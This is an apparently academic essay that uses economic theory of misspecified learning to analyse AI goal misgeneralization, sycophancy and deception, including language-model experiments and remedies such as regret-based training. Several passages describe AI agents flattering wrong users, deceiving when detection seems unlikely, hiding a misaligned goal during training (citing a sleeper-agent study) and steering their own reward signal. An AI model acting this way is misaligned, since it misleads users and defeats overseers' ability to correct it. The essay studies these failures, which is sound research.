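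The harm is limited because insincere comments damage the instructor's reputation. Suppose that praising a below-average performance, or criticizing an above-average one, reduces the instructor's payoff by twice the performance's distance from average. The instructor should then praise the better half of performances. Esponda and Pouzo's formula implies that the instructor ends up praising only the best 19 percent, and believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations while praise lowers it by 1.43. This error arises because no model available to the instructor allows for the tendency of extreme performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. It does not come from missing experience, since the instructor keeps using both praise and criticism.

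A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who face a progressive income tax. One assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, so this worker mistakes the average rate for the rate on additional income and works too much. The other fits a straight line to the tax bills. This model is also wrong, but near the worker's actual income its slope matches the true rate on additional income, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort.

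Learning can even make a misspecified learner worse off. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are certain they are more able than they really are. In a simplified version of one of its cases, a team leader has an ability of 5 but is sure it is 6, and a teammate has an ability of 5. The leader should delegate an amount of work equal to the teammate's ability. Output is the sum of the two abilities, minus half a unit for every unit of work the leader delegates above or below that amount.

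At first the leader judges the teammate correctly, delegates 5 and expects an output of 11. The output is only 10, so the leader concludes that the teammate is weaker than expected and delegates less. This lowers output further, which makes the teammate look weaker still. The process ends when the leader estimates the teammate's ability at 3 and delegates 3, because the output is then 9, as the leader expects.

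This belief correctly predicts the leader's average output, although no model the leader considers is true. It is therefore as stable as a confirmed belief, and one experiment would not permanently correct it. If the leader delegated 5 again, output would rise to 10 instead of the expected 8. But the leader could explain even a long run of such results by estimating the teammate's ability at about 4.3, and would then delegate too little and slide back toward 3. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, beliefs converge to the stable one with probability one.

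They also find that the error grows with the amount of output lost to a bad decision. If each unit of wrong delegation reduced output by three quarters of a unit, the leader would eventually estimate the teammate's ability at 1. Underconfidence does much less damage, because an underconfident leader who delegates too much sees output fall and becomes less optimistic about the teammate.

### One number for two questions

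Xu and colleagues use the theory to explain sycophancy. Their agent can either agree with a user who is wrong or give an honest correction, and it learns whether the user approves. It believes that users approve of agreement with some probability $\theta$ and of honesty with probability $1 - \theta$, so it cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

Let $p_S$ and $p_H$ be the true approval rates for sycophantic agreement and honesty, and let $\pi$ be the share of replies in which the agent agrees. The best-fitting value of $\theta$ is

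$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1 - \pi)(1 - p_H).$$

The agent counts approved agreements and disapproved corrections as evidence for agreement. $\theta^*$ is the share of all results that fall into these two groups, and the agent prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60 percent of the time and of honesty 80 percent of the time. Then $\theta^* = 0.2 + 0.4\,\pi$, which is above one half when the agent agrees in more than 75 percent of its replies. An agent that starts out agreeing often enough therefore concludes that agreement is better, although honesty would bring it more approval.

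An agent that always agrees has $\theta^* = 0.6$. It expects approval 60 percent of the time and gets it that often. Its only mistake is expecting that users would approve of honesty 40 percent of the time, so this equilibrium is self-confirming in the strict sense. An agent that agrees in exactly 75 percent of its replies is also in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because it expects approval half the time for either reply and is therefore indifferent between them. But that equilibrium is not self-confirming, because the agent gets approval 60 percent of the time when it agrees and 80 percent of the time when it is honest.

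Unlike the diner, this agent needs more than a little exploration. Suppose it gives 90 agreeing replies and 10 honest ones. On average, users approve of 54 of the agreeing replies and disapprove of 2 of the honest ones, so the agent counts 56 out of 100 in favor of agreement. It keeps agreeing, even though its record shows that honesty does better. An agent that kept a separate number for each action would eventually notice the difference.

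The trap also depends on missing feedback. If the agent could see after every reply how the user would have reacted to the other reply, it would weight both approval rates equally. Then $\theta^*$ would be above one half only if agreement had the higher rate, and even this crude model would lead to the right choice.

Xu and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half. The table applies their result to four cases.

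| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent with one number | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 40% | 70% | Is honest | Is honest |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on its early behavior | Is honest |
| 20% | 40% | Settles on neither | Is honest |

In the last case, each action looks worse than the other once the agent has taken it for long enough. Xu and colleagues say that no equilibrium exists here, but they count only equilibria in which the agent always does the same thing. Esponda and Pouzo also allow the agent to mix actions, and they prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. In the mixed equilibrium for this case, the agent agrees in a quarter of its replies.

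The same mathematics covers hallucination if fluent falsehood replaces agreement and accuracy replaces honesty. In both applications, Xu and colleagues assume the single number instead of deriving it from how language models work. Such assumptions are also common in the economic literature. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) observes that most papers take the learner's wrong model as given.

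The always-agreeing agent loses approval throughout training, so it resembles the urn bettor more than the coin agent, which earned full reward. Misspecification is also a poor explanation of the coin experiments. Suppose the coin agent could represent rewards only for reaching places, not objects. Moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels would barely lower its estimate of the reward at the end of the level, and it would keep running there. But Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, so their network could represent the right goal.

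### Honest for lack of evidence

Xu and colleagues' model of deception has a different structure. Honesty always pays 10. Deception pays 100 if it goes undetected and −100 if it does not. If the agent expects detection with probability $\theta$, deception is worth $100 - 200\,\theta$ to it, so it prefers honesty when $\theta$ is above

$$\frac{100 - 10}{100 - (-100)} = 0.45.$$

The agent can hold only beliefs about the detection rate that fall within a fixed range. If it deceives repeatedly, it settles on the value in that range closest to the true rate. If it is always honest, it learns nothing about detection, so every belief in the range fits its experience equally well. The table shows the results for three ranges when the true rate is 70 percent, a rate at which honesty is the better choice.

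| Detection rates the agent can believe in | Name in the paper | Stable behavior | Do its results contradict its belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | Locked-in deception | Deception | Yes |
| 10 to 60% | Brittle alignment | Honesty | No |
| 90 to 100% | Robust safety | Honesty | No |

The locked-in agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one. Deception is detected 70 percent of the time, but the agent cannot believe in a detection rate above 10 percent. It therefore expects to gain 80 points from each deception, when it actually loses 40 on average. The results of ten typical attempts would be about 30,000 times as probable under the true rate as under the agent's belief, but the true rate is not among its hypotheses. The agent is the opposite of the diner because it has plenty of evidence but cannot use it.

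The brittle agent's honesty is self-confirming because the agent receives the 10 points it expects every time and never gets evidence that would test its belief about detection. Xu and colleagues call this state "a self-confirming equilibrium of ignorance". Here the concept explains why good behavior lasts, although it is usually used to explain bad behavior.

This kind of honesty can persist even if monitoring is weak. Suppose the true detection rate is only 20 percent, but the agent assigns that rate a 30 percent probability and a rate of 60 percent the remaining 70 percent. It therefore expects detection 48 percent of the time, values deception at 4 points and stays honest. If it deceived once, perhaps through a random choice, and nobody noticed, its expected detection rate would fall to about 42 percent. It would then value deception at about 17 points and prefer it to honesty. An early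 detection could still return it to honesty, but a long run of undetected deceptions would make the change permanent.

Exploration could help the diner, but here it endangers good behavior. A patient agent even has a reason to explore, because it would gain 50 points per step from deceiving if the rate turned out to be 20 percent. A developer who saw only past behavior could not detect this danger, because the brittle agent and the pessimistic one have identical records as long as both stay honest.

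The pessimistic agent would also stay honest after a successful deception. It cannot believe that the detection rate is below 90 percent, so no number of successes could make deception look worthwhile to it. Its belief may be as false as the locked-in agent's, but the error keeps it honest.

### Two experiments with language models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. The models' parameters never changed. The researchers did ten runs of 50 steps for each setting. At each step, the prompt listed the model's last ten choices and their results. The researchers treated this list as the model's current belief, citing earlier work that describes learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference.

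In the sycophancy experiment, a user said something false, for instance that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues set the chance of a 1 separately for each choice, using a 10-by-10 grid of approval rates. They prompted the model to maximize the score and to check its history for what had earned a 1, but did not tell it what to believe. They assumed that the models had already learned to confuse satisfaction with agreement during their original training.

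The results broadly matched the four cases in the theory. The models were mostly honest when only honesty had an approval rate above one half, and mostly sycophantic when only agreement did. When both rates were high, behavior varied widely and some runs stuck with agreement. When both were low, the models switched often.

These patterns do not show that the models were using a single number. A model could follow a much simpler rule, repeating a choice that earned a 1 and switching after a 0. It would also switch more than half the time when both approval rates are below one half, and would tend to repeat itself when both are high. The short history could have a similar effect, because after ten agreements in a row the prompt contains no information about honesty. Language models often stop trying alternatives early in other tasks, so a lack of exploration might explain why some runs stayed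 sycophantic.

Xu and colleagues say that their results rule out standard equilibrium models, which assume that the agent has a correct model of the world. But a learner that could represent both approval rates might still not know them after 50 steps if it remembered only the last ten. A sharper test would make the model reply honestly in one step out of ten, set the approval rates at 60 percent for agreement and 80 percent for honesty, and show the model a much longer history. A learner that tracks only one number would keep preferring agreement, whereas one that tracks both rates should switch to honesty.

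The deception experiment used the payoffs of 100, 10 and −100, with true detection rates from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. Here the system prompts, instructions given to a model before its task, did supply the beliefs. One described the model as a hacker who put the risk of detection below 10 percent, and another as a cautious security researcher who put it above 90 percent. A third required the model to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 percent.

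Models with the hacker prompt deceived almost every time, even as the detection rate approached 100 percent. Models with the cautious prompt almost never did, even when detection was impossible. With the third prompt, they deceived less as the detection rate rose but often did not stop completely, even at rates above 45 percent.

The first two results mainly show that the models followed their instructions. The hacker prompt included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", which is the behavior the experiment was supposed to test. The prompts also changed more than beliefs. The cautious prompt listed safety as the model's highest priority, so the model may have avoided deception for that reason and not because it expected detection.

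The third result is hard to count for or against the theory. With that range of beliefs, deception is not an equilibrium when the true rate is above 45 percent. But the paper uses a broader concept, rationalizability, which also includes actions that a learner might keep returning to without settling on them. Both actions are rationalizable here, so almost any mixture of them would fit the prediction. The ten-step history may again partly explain the result, since after ten honest steps the model has no record of earlier detections and may return to deception.

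Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and does not vary smoothly with the size of its rewards, so they recommend shaping what an agent is able to believe. Their experiments do not support so strong a conclusion. The deception experiment never varied the payoffs, so it could not compare the effects of payoffs and beliefs. In the sycophancy experiment, approval rates had a large effect on behavior. Running more than 1.5 million interactions makes the measured rates more precise but does not overcome these limits.

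Payoffs matter even in their theory. If the penalty for detection were 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 45 percent to about 8 percent. After enough detections, the formerly locked-in agent would settle on the highest detection rate it can believe in, 10 percent. It would then expect −10 points from deception and choose honesty, without any change to the beliefs available to it.

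The experiments show that a prompt can make a language model persist in a losing strategy despite visible evidence against it, but they do not show that training produces beliefs with this effect, or that sycophancy in deployed models comes from representing users with too few numbers.

### Agents that doubt their own models

The agents in a Berk-Nash equilibrium never suspect that all their models might be wrong. Formenti studies players who do suspect it and want to guard against it. When such a player evaluates an action, she starts from a model she takes seriously and asks how badly the action could turn out if the truth were somewhat different. In one version of the theory, the value of action $a$ under model $q$ is

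$$W(a, q) = \min_p \big\{ U(a, p) + \lambda\, K(p, q) \big\}.$$

Here $U(a, p)$ is the average payoff if $p$ is true, and $K(p, q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$. The second term is a penalty that keeps the player from worrying about possibilities too far from her model. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty smaller, which means the player trusts her model less.

In the deception example, which the thesis does not discuss, an agent that distrusts its estimate of the detection rate can switch from deception to honesty. An agent that estimates the rate at 10 percent and fully trusts this estimate values deception at 80 points. As distrust grows, that value falls to about 51 at $\lambda = 100$ and about 7.5 at $\lambda = 50$, which is less than the 10 points from honesty. At $\lambda = 50$, the agent still considers 10 percent its best estimate but acts as if the rate were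 about 86 percent.

Formenti's equilibrium requires beliefs to fit the evidence more closely than Berk-Nash equilibrium does. Every model that a player takes seriously must predict her long-run feedback exactly, although the true model need not be among them. This requirement rules out the locked-in deceiver, whose results contradict everything it can believe, but not the distrustful honest agent, because honesty produces no evidence about detection.

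More informative feedback shrinks the set of these equilibria, but more aversion to uncertainty does not always enlarge it. Battigalli and colleagues found that greater aversion to ambiguity enlarges the set, but they assumed that players trust that one of the models they consider is true. Formenti recovers this pattern by adding two conditions, including that players can observe their own payoffs.

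A smaller set of equilibria is not necessarily better. Suppose that after every honest step the brittle agent could see whether a deception would have gone undetected. It would then learn the true detection rate. A rate of 70 percent would give it a sound reason to stay honest, but at 20 percent honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. An agent with enough distrust would stay honest in both cases. With $\lambda = 50$, it would value deception at about −23 points even after long experience had shown a detection rate of 20 percent.

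## Is the error in what the system believes or in what it wants?

The diner always wants good food, the urn bettor always wants to win, and the agent that weighs honesty against deception always wants points. They go wrong only about facts. The coin agent seems to go wrong in a different way, which leads to the main objection to treating goal misgeneralization as a self-confirming equilibrium:

1. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner's preferences are fixed and only its beliefs can be wrong.
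2. In goal misgeneralization, the system's preferences are wrong, and its beliefs may all be true.
3. Self-confirming equilibrium therefore describes a different failure.

The claim about self-confirming equilibrium is true by definition, since the equilibrium's two conditions take the learner's payoffs as given. The claim about goal misgeneralization is harder to judge. The learner here is the agent, since it makes little sense to ask what a training process wants.

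### Perfect knowledge and the wrong goal

The strongest support for the objection comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which proves that an agent can understand its environment perfectly and still misgeneralize its goal. The paper treats an agent as a rule that supplies a policy for each distribution of situations. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of training distributions, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if they make exactly the same policies optimal in every training distribution:

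$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal S.$$

The goal $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, in at least one distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very poor for $U$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for $U$ throughout training but is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very poor for $U$ on new distributions. In the coin game, $U$ is reaching the coin and $\tilde U$ is reaching the wall, and the two goals diverge when the coin is not at the wall.

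The paper then assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, it may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that has a correct model of its environment and always picks the best policy for $\tilde U$. In training, that policy is also best for $U$, so the agent performs perfectly and training may produce it. Where the goals diverge, the agent pursues $\tilde U$ and does very badly by $U$, even though its model of the environment is correct.

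The result shows that this can happen but not that it is likely. A training method that favored coins over walls would avoid it. The definition of ambiguity is also strict enough to exclude the agent that hoarded keys, because collecting every key and opening no chests would be optimal for a reward for keys but not for a reward for chests.

The proof also doesn't settle the objection, because the agent's model is correct only "up to the utility function", which leaves open what the agent believes about reward. The agent might know that the wall earns nothing and run there anyway, or it might think that the wall earns the reward.

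In the paper's main application, a system may learn to copy a human engineer's answers. Suppose it is judging computer code and meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the system has a correct model of the situation, it knows that the code is faulty and that the engineer would approve it. If it has learned to match the engineer's answer, it calls the code correct despite knowing about the bug, so a false belief cannot explain its answer.

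More capable systems may be more likely to fail in this way. The paper draws on a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that acts almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. False beliefs about the environment would then become a less plausible explanation for failure as capability grows. But the theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision affects only its score. It doesn't cover the coin game, where every move changes what the agent faces next.

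### Treating a goal as a belief about reward

A defender of the equilibrium account can reply that the agent's fixed preference is for reward. The claim that the agent wants the wall then becomes the claim that it believes the wall earns reward, which is how the coin game was written as a self-confirming equilibrium.

In some agents, the same component holds both beliefs and goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses PlaNet, an agent that plans with learned models. Its transition model predicts which situation will follow from an action, and its reward model predicts how much reward a situation will bring. PlaNet uses these models to compare many sequences of actions and favors those with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, Ngo and colleagues count those outcomes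 as the agent's goals. But the reward model also makes predictions that later rewards can contradict. If it wrongly predicts reward at the wall, that error is both a false belief and a wrong goal.

A belief about reward can also be harder to test than the one in the coin game. An agent that has to work out what people are rewarding it for may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute this conclusion. Moving the coin would not help, because every success still involves sending the reward, wherever the coin is.

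The reply works only for agents that want reward, and training may not produce such agents. Turner gives one reason for doubt, arguing that reward strengthens whatever ways of thinking led to it. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an online essay, gives another by comparing two AIs that both make people happy during training. One cares about "making people happy" but has a distorted idea of what that means, and later locks people in cells and drugs them. The other never cared about happiness, and its helpful behavior came from a balance of other goals, such as desires for energy and memory. We could describe the first AI as mistaken about what earned it reward, but the second may have no beliefs about what earned it reward.

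### Why behavior alone does not settle it

People explain the same behavior sometimes by an agent's beliefs and sometimes by its preferences. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants wrote explanations for the choices of an agent whose beliefs and preferences they did not know. Some suggested a false belief, such as that a noodle shop was open, and others suggested a preference for one donut store over another.

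Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior by itself cannot decide between such explanations. They split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner gives

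$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The proof is short because one possible planner ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. The coin agent could therefore be a good planner that wants to reach the wall, or one that wants coins but has false beliefs about how to get them. It could also want to avoid the wall and always choose the worst action by its own standard.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. A short program can reverse both the planner and the reward function, which leaves the behavior unchanged, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, unlike in inverse reinforcement learning problems where the agent is known to act optimally. To infer the goal, we need some assumption about how the agent plans that doesn't come from its behavior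 or from a preference for simplicity.

Even when we know what an agent wants, its training behavior may not reveal what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that wants good outcomes and chooses between two treatments. It correctly predicts the results of both for its training patients. Two models of the disease fit those results exactly but make different predictions for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. The table shows the chance of a good outcome, calculated from the paper's equations.

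| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug, if the first model is true | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug, if the other model is true | 80% | 40% |

If the first model is true but the AI has learned the other one, it gives treatment A to patients on the second drug, and only 20 percent of them do well instead of 80 percent. The AI's goal is fine and its error is a false belief about medicine, though an observer might conclude that it does not care about these patients. Training could not have exposed the error, even if the AI had tried both treatments on every training patient.

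### Telling the agent that the coin counts

A better test is to give the agent the missing information and see what it does. Suppose that just before a level where the coin is in a side passage, someone tells the agent that only the coin earns reward. The Bayesian learner from the coin game gives the wall a probability of 0.8, so it changes course if it thinks such messages are right more than 80 percent of the time. If it thinks they are right 99 percent of the time, its probability for the wall drops to about 4 percent. An agent that wants the wall for its own sake can believe the message completely and still run to the wall.

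Showing the agent a level with a moved coin works the same way as telling it, as long as it can observe and remember its rewards.

Langosco and colleagues note that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Learning about evolution does not usually change these priorities, so the difference lies in what people want rather than in what they believe.

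Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that fails the test. When it learns to schedule Alice's social life, she always meets friends in restaurants. During a pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant tries to talk her into a restaurant instead and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It already knows she prefers a video call, so telling it again would not help.

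*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention with a related test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to take another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway, she would stop. In the coin game, the test is to guarantee the agent 10 points whatever it does. An agent that runs to the wall only for reward would then have no reason to go there.

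The table also covers a third possibility, that the agent has only a habit of moving right. The table applies when the agent understands what it is told and will not be trained further.

| Change to the game | Agent that wants reward and thinks the wall earns it | Agent that wants the wall | Agent with a habit of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone says that only the coin earns reward | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Moves right |
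| The agent gets 10 points whatever it does | Has no reason to go anywhere | Goes to the wall | Moves right |
| The wall is on the left | Goes left | Goes left | Moves right |

The original coin agent cannot take the first two tests, because it sees only the game's images and nobody can tell it anything. Its run through the permeable wall looks most like the habit. Retraining it on levels with moved coins can't replace those tests, because retraining could change what it wants as well as what it believes, so successful retraining doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

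The sphere agent came closer to taking the test, since it could observe its own penalties. It still followed the wrong partner, which seems to be evidence that the error was not only a false belief, unless the agent had never learned to use penalties as information. A good test would first check that the agent can use the same kind of information in another task. For the language models that kept choosing option A, a natural version would be to state in the prompt that the options have been shuffled.

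Changing course is not conclusive either. An agent that wants the wall might go to the coin because it expects developers to retrain it otherwise. Ward and colleagues find that their behavioral test matches what the agent intends only if the agent acts optimally across changes to its environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a strange enough planner could produce any result. The tests can therefore separate false beliefs from unwanted goals only if we assume the agent acts fairly sensibly on what it believes and wants.

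Under that assumption, the objection succeeds for some systems and fails for others. Self-confirming equilibrium describes an agent well if the agent would go to the coin once it knew that the coin earned the reward, but it does not describe an agent that would run to the wall even then, or the one that knowingly approves faulty code.

### When better knowledge makes things worse

If a system has the wrong goal, teaching it more about the world may make its failures worse. Ngo and colleagues explain this with a planning agent like PlaNet. Improving the agent's transition model would probably reduce failures of competence. But if its reward model is wrong, the improvement also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

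Suppose the reward model predicts 10 points for the wall, and the coin is in a side passage. With a poor transition model, the agent reaches the wall on half the levels and wanders on the rest, finding the coin on one in five of those. It earns 1 point per level on average. With a perfect transition model, it always reaches the wall and earns nothing.

Better navigation makes the agent worse whether it has a false belief about reward or wants the wall for its own sake, so this effect does not tell us which is true. Knowledge of what earns reward would distinguish the two cases, because it would correct only the agent with the false belief. Ngo and colleagues warn against assuming that a highly capable system will adopt the right goal because it understands what its developers want. Training shapes the system's goals by favoring whatever earns reward and is easy to learn, so the system does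 not choose them.

Such knowledge could even protect the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues compare two agents whose goals differ from the training reward. One looks only one step ahead, so it acts on its goal during training and loses reward until training changes that goal. The other looks further ahead and does what earns reward throughout training, so its goal survives and it can pursue it later. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment. In the largest models, this behavior often persisted through safety training. Because the researchers trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows that the behavior can last but not that it arises naturally.

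An agent of the second kind understands its situation and hides its goal from training. It does not fit a self-confirming equilibrium, because it does not lack evidence. Varying the levels would not necessarily expose it.

The essay *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* argues that today's AI systems learn concepts like honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the systems want. Natural selection, by contrast, had no way to point human motives directly at genetic fitness. The essay accepts that an AI can know what "honesty" means without caring about it. Its argument is a reason for some optimism about language models, but it gives no estimate of how often early learning has this effect.

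### What if the system has stopped learning?

Another objection is that many deployed systems no longer learn, because their developers have frozen the network's parameters, or weights. An equilibrium is a state in which a learner has no reason to change, but a frozen system can't change even if it has a reason to, so the coin agent is not in equilibrium when it runs past the coin.

That is true of the moment of failure, but the equilibrium is supposed to explain what happened earlier. Suppose the urn bettor settles on green, writes "always bet on green" on a card, and gives the card to someone who bets on a different urn. The instruction doesn't change however much the card's new owner loses, but the bettor's equilibrium still explains why the bettor wrote it.

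On this view, the learner is the training process, and the equilibrium describes where training stopped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a similar resting point, where a training algorithm, given an agent and a set of data, returns the same agent. Treating training as the learner also weakens the objection about wants. The training rewards fit either goal, so missing evidence can help explain why an unwanted goal survives training, even when the agent has no false belief. But this view uses only part of the economic concept, because a resting point of training need not be anyone's best reply to a belief.

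The reply also depends on training having reached a self-confirming equilibrium. If more training on the same levels would have removed the error, the developer stopped too early, and that explains the error without an equilibrium.

A language model with frozen weights can still learn from the text in its context, so one conversation can correct a false belief, but the correction disappears when the conversation ends. Suppose a model starts each conversation with a probability of 0.8 for the wall and plays ten levels where the coin is not at the wall. A good Bayesian learner would go to the wall once, receive nothing, and collect the next nine coins. In the next conversation, it would make the same mistake. If each conversation contained only one level, it would fail every time, even though it learned something each time.

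Learning in context can also introduce new errors. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which the examples in a prompt always had A as the correct answer. Language models followed this pattern even when it led to wrong answers, and they gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. So asking a model why it chose an answer may not reveal what it has learned.

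If training continues after release, the system also trains on the new situations it meets, and the old equilibrium may end. In the original coin game, levels with the coin elsewhere would supply the missing evidence, but in the version with the side tunnel, the system could keep to the main route and learn nothing. The correction may also come too late, as with the tree-cutting agent.

Continued learning creates another problem if the agent can influence what it learns about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) tests this in a small grid world, where an agent can ask its father or its mother whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the banker's money if banking is the right goal, but only 1 for reaching the doctor's stethoscope if medicine is. An agent that can affect the answer therefore has a reason to steer it toward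 "banker". The paper reports that agents with this kind of influence may learn the wrong goal, take steps to learn what they already know, or refuse to learn. Unlike the diner, who avoids the evidence by accident, these agents have an incentive to choose which evidence they get. Treating a goal as a belief therefore allows correction only if the agent cannot gain by controlling the evidence.

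## What would break the equilibrium, and has it worked?

A false belief lasts in a self-confirming equilibrium because the learner can hold the belief, sees evidence that fits it, and acts on it, and because nobody who knows better steps in. Researchers have tried to remove each of these conditions, mostly without thinking of equilibria, so their results are a reasonable test of whether the model predicts which interventions work.

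### Training where the agent does worst

Moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the coin agent's failure, but a developer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking of moving it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a way to find such levels without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn. The learner here is the training process, and a second program, called the adversary, chooses the levels. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in level $\theta$ and what the current policy $\pi$ earns there:

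$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta).$$

For a coin agent that always runs to the wall, three kinds of level would compare like this.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the wall | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin in a side passage | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary therefore keeps picking levels with the coin in a side passage until the agent goes there. An adversary that picked levels for low scores instead could settle on ones where the coin is sealed off, from which no agent can learn because none can reach the coin. The researchers also tried this version, and it produced agents that did badly in every kind of level.

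The training aims to make the agent's highest regret in any level as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any mix of levels after training. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, because a failure in 1 percent of levels hardly lowers the average score, even though it leaves the highest regret at 10. The guarantee gets weaker if the adversary misses the worst levels or the agent sees only part of each level, and it does not cover levels the adversary could not have chosen.

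In practice, the adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new ones from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. A more advanced version also edits copies of stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point. This extra work roughly doubled the training time in the two simpler games.

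The results were mostly good. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training still failed when 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while every regret-based method succeeded. The best method altered levels and used a route-finding program to calculate the highest possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three games tested whenever training included any levels that broke the usual pattern, even one in 100,000. Some agents still did badly when the cheese was in certain positions.

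The method failed when the training mix had no contrary levels and the alterations could not create any. When the researchers let the alterations move the cheese, training succeeded even from a mix with the cheese always in the corner. The equilibrium model predicts this for a belief that training cannot test, because the new levels supply the missing evidence. It does not predict the results at 1 percent, where the evidence was already present and the adversary helped by making it more common.

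The method also failed in the game with keys and chests unless it could calculate the best return exactly. Otherwise, the adversary has to estimate regret as the highest return the agent has ever had in a level minus its current average there. If an agent always heads for the corner and has never reached the cheese in some level, both are zero, so the adversary estimates zero regret and discards the level that would have exposed the mistake. Much like the diner, the adversary fails to collect evidence against its estimate because the estimate is low. One lucky success would correct it, but such successes are rare when there are many keys and few chests, and there the altering method did worse than ordinary training.

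Regret-based training is less certain to help with errors that go untested because of the learner's own choices. In the version of the coin game with a second coin in a side tunnel, the learner always takes the main route and earns 7 points on average when it could earn 9. If every level has this layout, its regret is 2 everywhere, and choosing levels by regret changes nothing. The guarantee implies that a policy with minimal regret would use the tunnel, but it doesn't cover how the learner would come to try it. An adversary that could remove the coin at the wall would do better, because the learner would discover on its first visit that the wall itself gives no points.

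### Keeping more than one goal in play

The guarantee assumes the reward is correct even in strange levels. Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) drops that assumption. Its learner, a robot with explicit beliefs about what its designer wants, treats the reward she wrote as evidence about the training setting only.

Let $w^*$ be the weights she really puts on features such as grass and lava, and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down. The robot assumes that she chose them with probability

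$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ counts how much of each feature the robot would meet in training if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. If the training maps have no lava, the count for lava is zero, and its true weight drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays where it started, whatever number she wrote for it.

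Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe. Suppose it assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points, and a route through lava saves 1 point. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible case, so it values the shortcut at −9 and goes around.

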